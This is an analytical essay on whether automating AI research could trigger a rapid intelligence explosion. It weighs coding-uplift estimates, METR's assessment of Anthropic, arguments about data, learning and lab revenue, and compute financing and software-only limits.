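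An Anthropic risk report from February relied on a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

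Kokotajlo puts current coding uplift at 2x, between METR's estimate of 1.2x and the staff's 4x. He assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 1.2x would add about a year, and starting from 4x would subtract about eight months. Changing the doubling time from five months to ten would matter more, adding 21 months.

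The doubling time comes largely from the staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The group argues that exaggeration by staff would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had grown between surveys. But a change in the sample or the kind of average could also distort it. The 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who think the true figure is longer.

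A better test is whether models are improving faster. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

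If total AI progress doubled, software progress may have more than doubled. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in 2025 that about half of AI progress came from using more computing power for training. If that half continued at its old pace, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab improves algorithms three times as fast in January 2027 as it would without AI. A tripling would put Anthropic close to the scenario's schedule, although METR compared two periods rather than research with and without AI at the same date. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in August that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

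Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than the index, though he may have been referring to newer models.

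Google DeepMind's results are the clearest sign that a lab can adopt AI heavily without a matching acceleration in its research, since AI was already writing most of the lab's code. Anthropic's results suggest that adoption does speed up work, at least on tasks with clear goals. Neither lab's results show whether m exceeds β, because automating part of research can double its pace even if m is below β. In that case, progress would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

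### What could hold the loop back

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks friction will offset much of the gain. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is transforming work at the labs, but he expects that progress will look in hindsight closer to linear than exponential.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one measure at a time, such as how well a model predicts text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. In an earlier post, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he gives an example from his own team, which found that a small set of artificial data for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

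Lambert also doubts that labs can use huge numbers of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and similar agents tend to produce similar ideas. Finally, computing power is scarce and people at the lab compete for it. He thinks leaders are unlikely to give agents unrestricted control of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

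Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 post that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. Its superhuman coders speed up research only fivefold, and Greenblatt guesses threefold. The larger speed-ups come from AI that beats humans at the whole job, including messy work with data and the search for new approaches. Such AI could also think of the 300 tasks itself, which answers Lambert's later point about supervision.

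Greenblatt expects unaided humans to need roughly 3 to 10 years to get from superhuman coders to such AI, rather than 30. He notes that the field took about ten years to get from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, to GPT-4, though he concedes that much of that progress came from growth in computing power. He also thinks leaders would have a strong reason to give successful AI researchers the chips. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has been falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so anything that made it fall much faster would soon pay for itself.

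Greenblatt's reply works if AI can learn the whole job. More fundamentally, Lambert doubts that it will do so soon. People still steer most code changes at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, though their success rate doubled in seven months. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. But those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, and Lambert's objection is about research that lacks them.

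Even AI that could do the whole job would have to wait for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that if every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same chips, research would go only about 7 times faster. To go much faster than that, AI has to choose better experiments than any human. A comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests that the best employee at an AI company is perhaps 10 times better at using computing power than the median one. AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 10 × 10 = 100 times better than that employee. Lifland's latest estimate of the gap in research taste is a factor of 4, which would make such AI only 4 × 4 = 16 times better.

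## What labs still need from the wider economy

A lab that adopts AI immediately still depends on the wider economy. Its models learn from what people outside the lab know and do, and customers and investors pay for its chips. If this knowledge or funding depends on how widely AI has spread, slow adoption elsewhere could slow an intelligence explosion inside the lab.

### Practice data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes the fullest case that labs need data from deployment. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

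Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Labs now add many abilities one at a time by training models on simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, describes each one as a week's work for an engineer fixing a single failure in a frontier model. Reed sees no reason this unevenness would end once AI did the research.

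Most jobs leave no record that a model could practise on. Code is an exception because the text is the work. For most other work, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, and Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from the same data, can't help if there is no data.

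Reed doesn't think simulations can give models broad ability either. A lab that simulates a job can't easily tell whether its models are getting better at the real one. Reed also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act, since nobody knows what customers will prefer until someone offers them a choice. Broad ability would therefore have to come from deploying AI throughout the economy, or from labs recreating parts of the economy themselves, which would be slow and expensive.

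As evidence that scores mislead, Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the coding solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept. The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), for which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Most of these had passed the automatic grader of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. That figure already adjusts for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

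Reed's figure is therefore right, although ordinary software tests did the grading, not AI. But METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Reed also infers that labs can raise scores without producing more code that maintainers would accept. That roughly happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Over the whole period, acceptance also rose, though by about 10 percentage points a year less than the scores, and METR considers the evidence for even that difference weak.

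The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw. Automatic scores are therefore a noisy guide to real ability. METR needed four paid reviewers to check them, so in this case labs can correct the scores cheaply, without the software industry having to adopt AI.

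Learning from real-world use is much slower where mistakes are dangerous. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, better self-driving cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which made the cars better still. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. They expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

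The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. In its view, self-driving cars took decades because today's AI learns inefficiently, and nothing suggests that AI must remain inefficient or stop improving at the human level. The comparison is slightly unfair because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move. But almost none of that experience came from driving, so general knowledge can evidently replace most of the practice a particular skill would otherwise require.

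The group also points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a more efficient learner might learn a lot from them. This is a good answer to the claim that no data exists, though the logs are probably much more useful for some jobs than for others. Users often come back with the error message after asking for help with a program, but they have less reason to report how a negotiation went. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project concedes that data limits probably lengthen timelines.

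The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" Reed cites, expects progress beyond human-level AI to come mainly from continual learning, or learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes copies of a model doing different jobs and bringing what they learn back to a central model. But he expects diminishing returns as more copies are deployed. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

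If Patel is right about that, a lab would need perhaps a few thousand cooperative customers in each occupation. That falls far short of widespread adoption across the economy, and about a quarter of American businesses already use AI. Labs can also buy practice data. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. So the premise that a lab needs no new outside data is false, but a lab can get much of that data without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise around AI.

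### Learning to learn

A lab could avoid most of this work if it built AI that picked up new jobs as quickly as people do, because such AI wouldn't need to know everything before it left the lab. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop it in isolation, because they would need a diverse set of real problems, like the one evolution had, to tell which learning algorithm was better. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to create that ability. He expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

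Evolution is a poor example for Reed's purpose. People can learn calculus and chess, which our distant ancestors never practised, so an ability to learn that developed on some problems can work on very different ones. A lab can also test learning directly by giving AI an unfamiliar task with clear results and measuring how fast it improves. The research organisation Epoch AI has built such a test around a complex board game. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience.

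That supports Reed and Patel's view of the AI of July 2026. It also gives labs a way to measure progress on learning without any customers. The danger, as in Reed's title, is that a model might become excellent at learning board games but stay poor at learning jobs. A lab would have to try the model on real work to find out, but a modest number of trials might be enough.

AI research is easier for an AI to practise than most work. A reader replying to Lambert on Interconnects notes that a lab can measure whether an AI's idea improved a model, and can train AI to forecast the results of training runs. Reed largely accepts this for coding, where a lab benefits from being its own customer. His argument therefore casts more doubt on how broad the resulting AI's abilities would be than on whether the loop would work. If he is right, the loop might produce AI that is superhuman at programming and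 AI research but can't run a large company. That AI could still be dangerous, since hacking is a kind of programming.

### What slow adoption says about ability

Patel also calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for how little value AI has created outside coding. He thinks the models lack the necessary abilities. Firms hire people all the time, and he argues that truly human-like AI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. A firm could also copy an AI that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025, he put the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below that.

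The gap was smaller than he thought, and it has shrunk since. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the first figure is three orders of magnitude too small, not four. Anthropic alone reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) supplies the other half of the total, which is now about $131 billion. Wages of $30 trillion are about 230 times as much. (The total is rough, because the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently.)

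This growth supports Patel's view that useful AI spreads quickly. You and Bye suggest that revenue may have taken off because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. By the same reasoning, though, the growth is evidence that AI has gained abilities it lacked when Patel wrote. He expected the models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and one more doubling would bring revenue to that level.

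That doubling may take a while. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow in October or November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth will slow, possibly sharply. Its $81 billion figure is also an extrapolation from a few weeks of sales, and Ehsan calculates that annualising its revenue for the whole third quarter gives about $68 billion.

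Even if slow adoption reveals abilities that AI lacks, AI research may not need them. Labs can check the results of much of this research automatically, and they have strong reason to concentrate on it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models will perform well below their potential on unrelated tasks, because top researchers will be working on abilities that speed up AI research. If that happens, teachers' and novelists' experience of AI will be a poor guide to what it can do inside a lab.

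Labs spend heavily on teaching models to use spreadsheets and make slides, skills that aren't needed to automate AI research. Patel infers that labs expect their models to generalise poorly. Another explanation is that businesses pay for those skills and labs need the money.

### Money and chips

Labs spend revenue on chips, the chips help them produce better AI, and better AI brings in more revenue. Weak adoption could interrupt this cycle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

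Most of these costs are fixed for years ahead. Of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI looks more exposed, because its losses widened even as quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

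Investors became more nervous in the autumn, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Yet Anthropic went public during this slump and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Earlier that month it had expected to raise at most about $64 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

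Lenders had been willing even earlier. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. The remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection and carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. In August, before share prices fell, Epoch AI concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the immediate limit on computing power. The success of Anthropic's share sale suggests that this still holds for the strongest lab.

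Demand would clearly have to fall a long way before Anthropic lost the chips it has already ordered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which would bring the total to about $212 billion. Anthropic would then need another $240 billion to meet its obligations to the end of 2030, or about $56 billion a year. It could meet them even if its revenue fell by 30% from October's rate and stayed there. That figure is too optimistic, because it leaves out salaries and every other cost.

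Weak demand would slow the growth of Anthropic's computing power much sooner. If its spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $100 billion over the 12 months after September, well above the $70.7 billion of existing obligations. Lenders and shareholders would pay the difference only if they believed the customers would come later.

### How far software can go on the same chips

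A lab might not need more chips if it could make enough progress through better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* describes how automated researchers could improve model design, training methods, data, and the tools around models on existing hardware. Losing customers could help this research for a while, because the chips that served them would become available for experiments.

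Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, think this would soon run out. But *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, their essay, mainly makes a claim about the economy, which is that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. They estimate that research and development has produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and firms spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. In a discussion of the essay, one of them clarifies that automating research alone would raise economic output much less than automating labour broadly. They don't deny that technological progress matters. Even if they are right about the economy, a lab could still build superintelligence before AI is widely used in ordinary jobs.

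Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes such varied skills that AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. They judge that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform require abstract reasoning alone. This example applies poorly to AI research, which doesn't involve physical tasks like handling tissue samples. Their point that researchers must manage long, messy projects is more relevant.

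The other argument is that research needs experiments as well as thought. A lab that ran short of chips for experiments would need more, and AI could speed up chip production only if it spread through the whole chip supply chain and probably beyond. How much this limits research depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, if σ is below 1 and the two inputs matter equally at the start, unlimited thought on a fixed number of chips makes research at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times faster.

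The limit is about 5 times if σ is 0.7 and 512 times if σ is 0.9, and there is no limit if σ is 1 or above. Erdil and Barnett take 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and calculate that an explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. The doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress that METR measured is well under both limits, so it doesn't show which value of σ is right.

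The formula is also too strict if software improves the experiments. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more small experiments, and better research taste helps too. But experiments on the largest models would still need a lot of compute, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

If better software can drive most of the progress, labs' existing chip contracts may last through the takeoff. Lifland's median forecast for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years, while Anthropic's lease on its Google chips runs for five. A takeoff that lasted a decade would outlast the lease, and paying customers would have to fund its later years. Weak adoption could harm a lab more before takeoff begins, because the lab would reach the automated coder later and have fewer chips to run it on.
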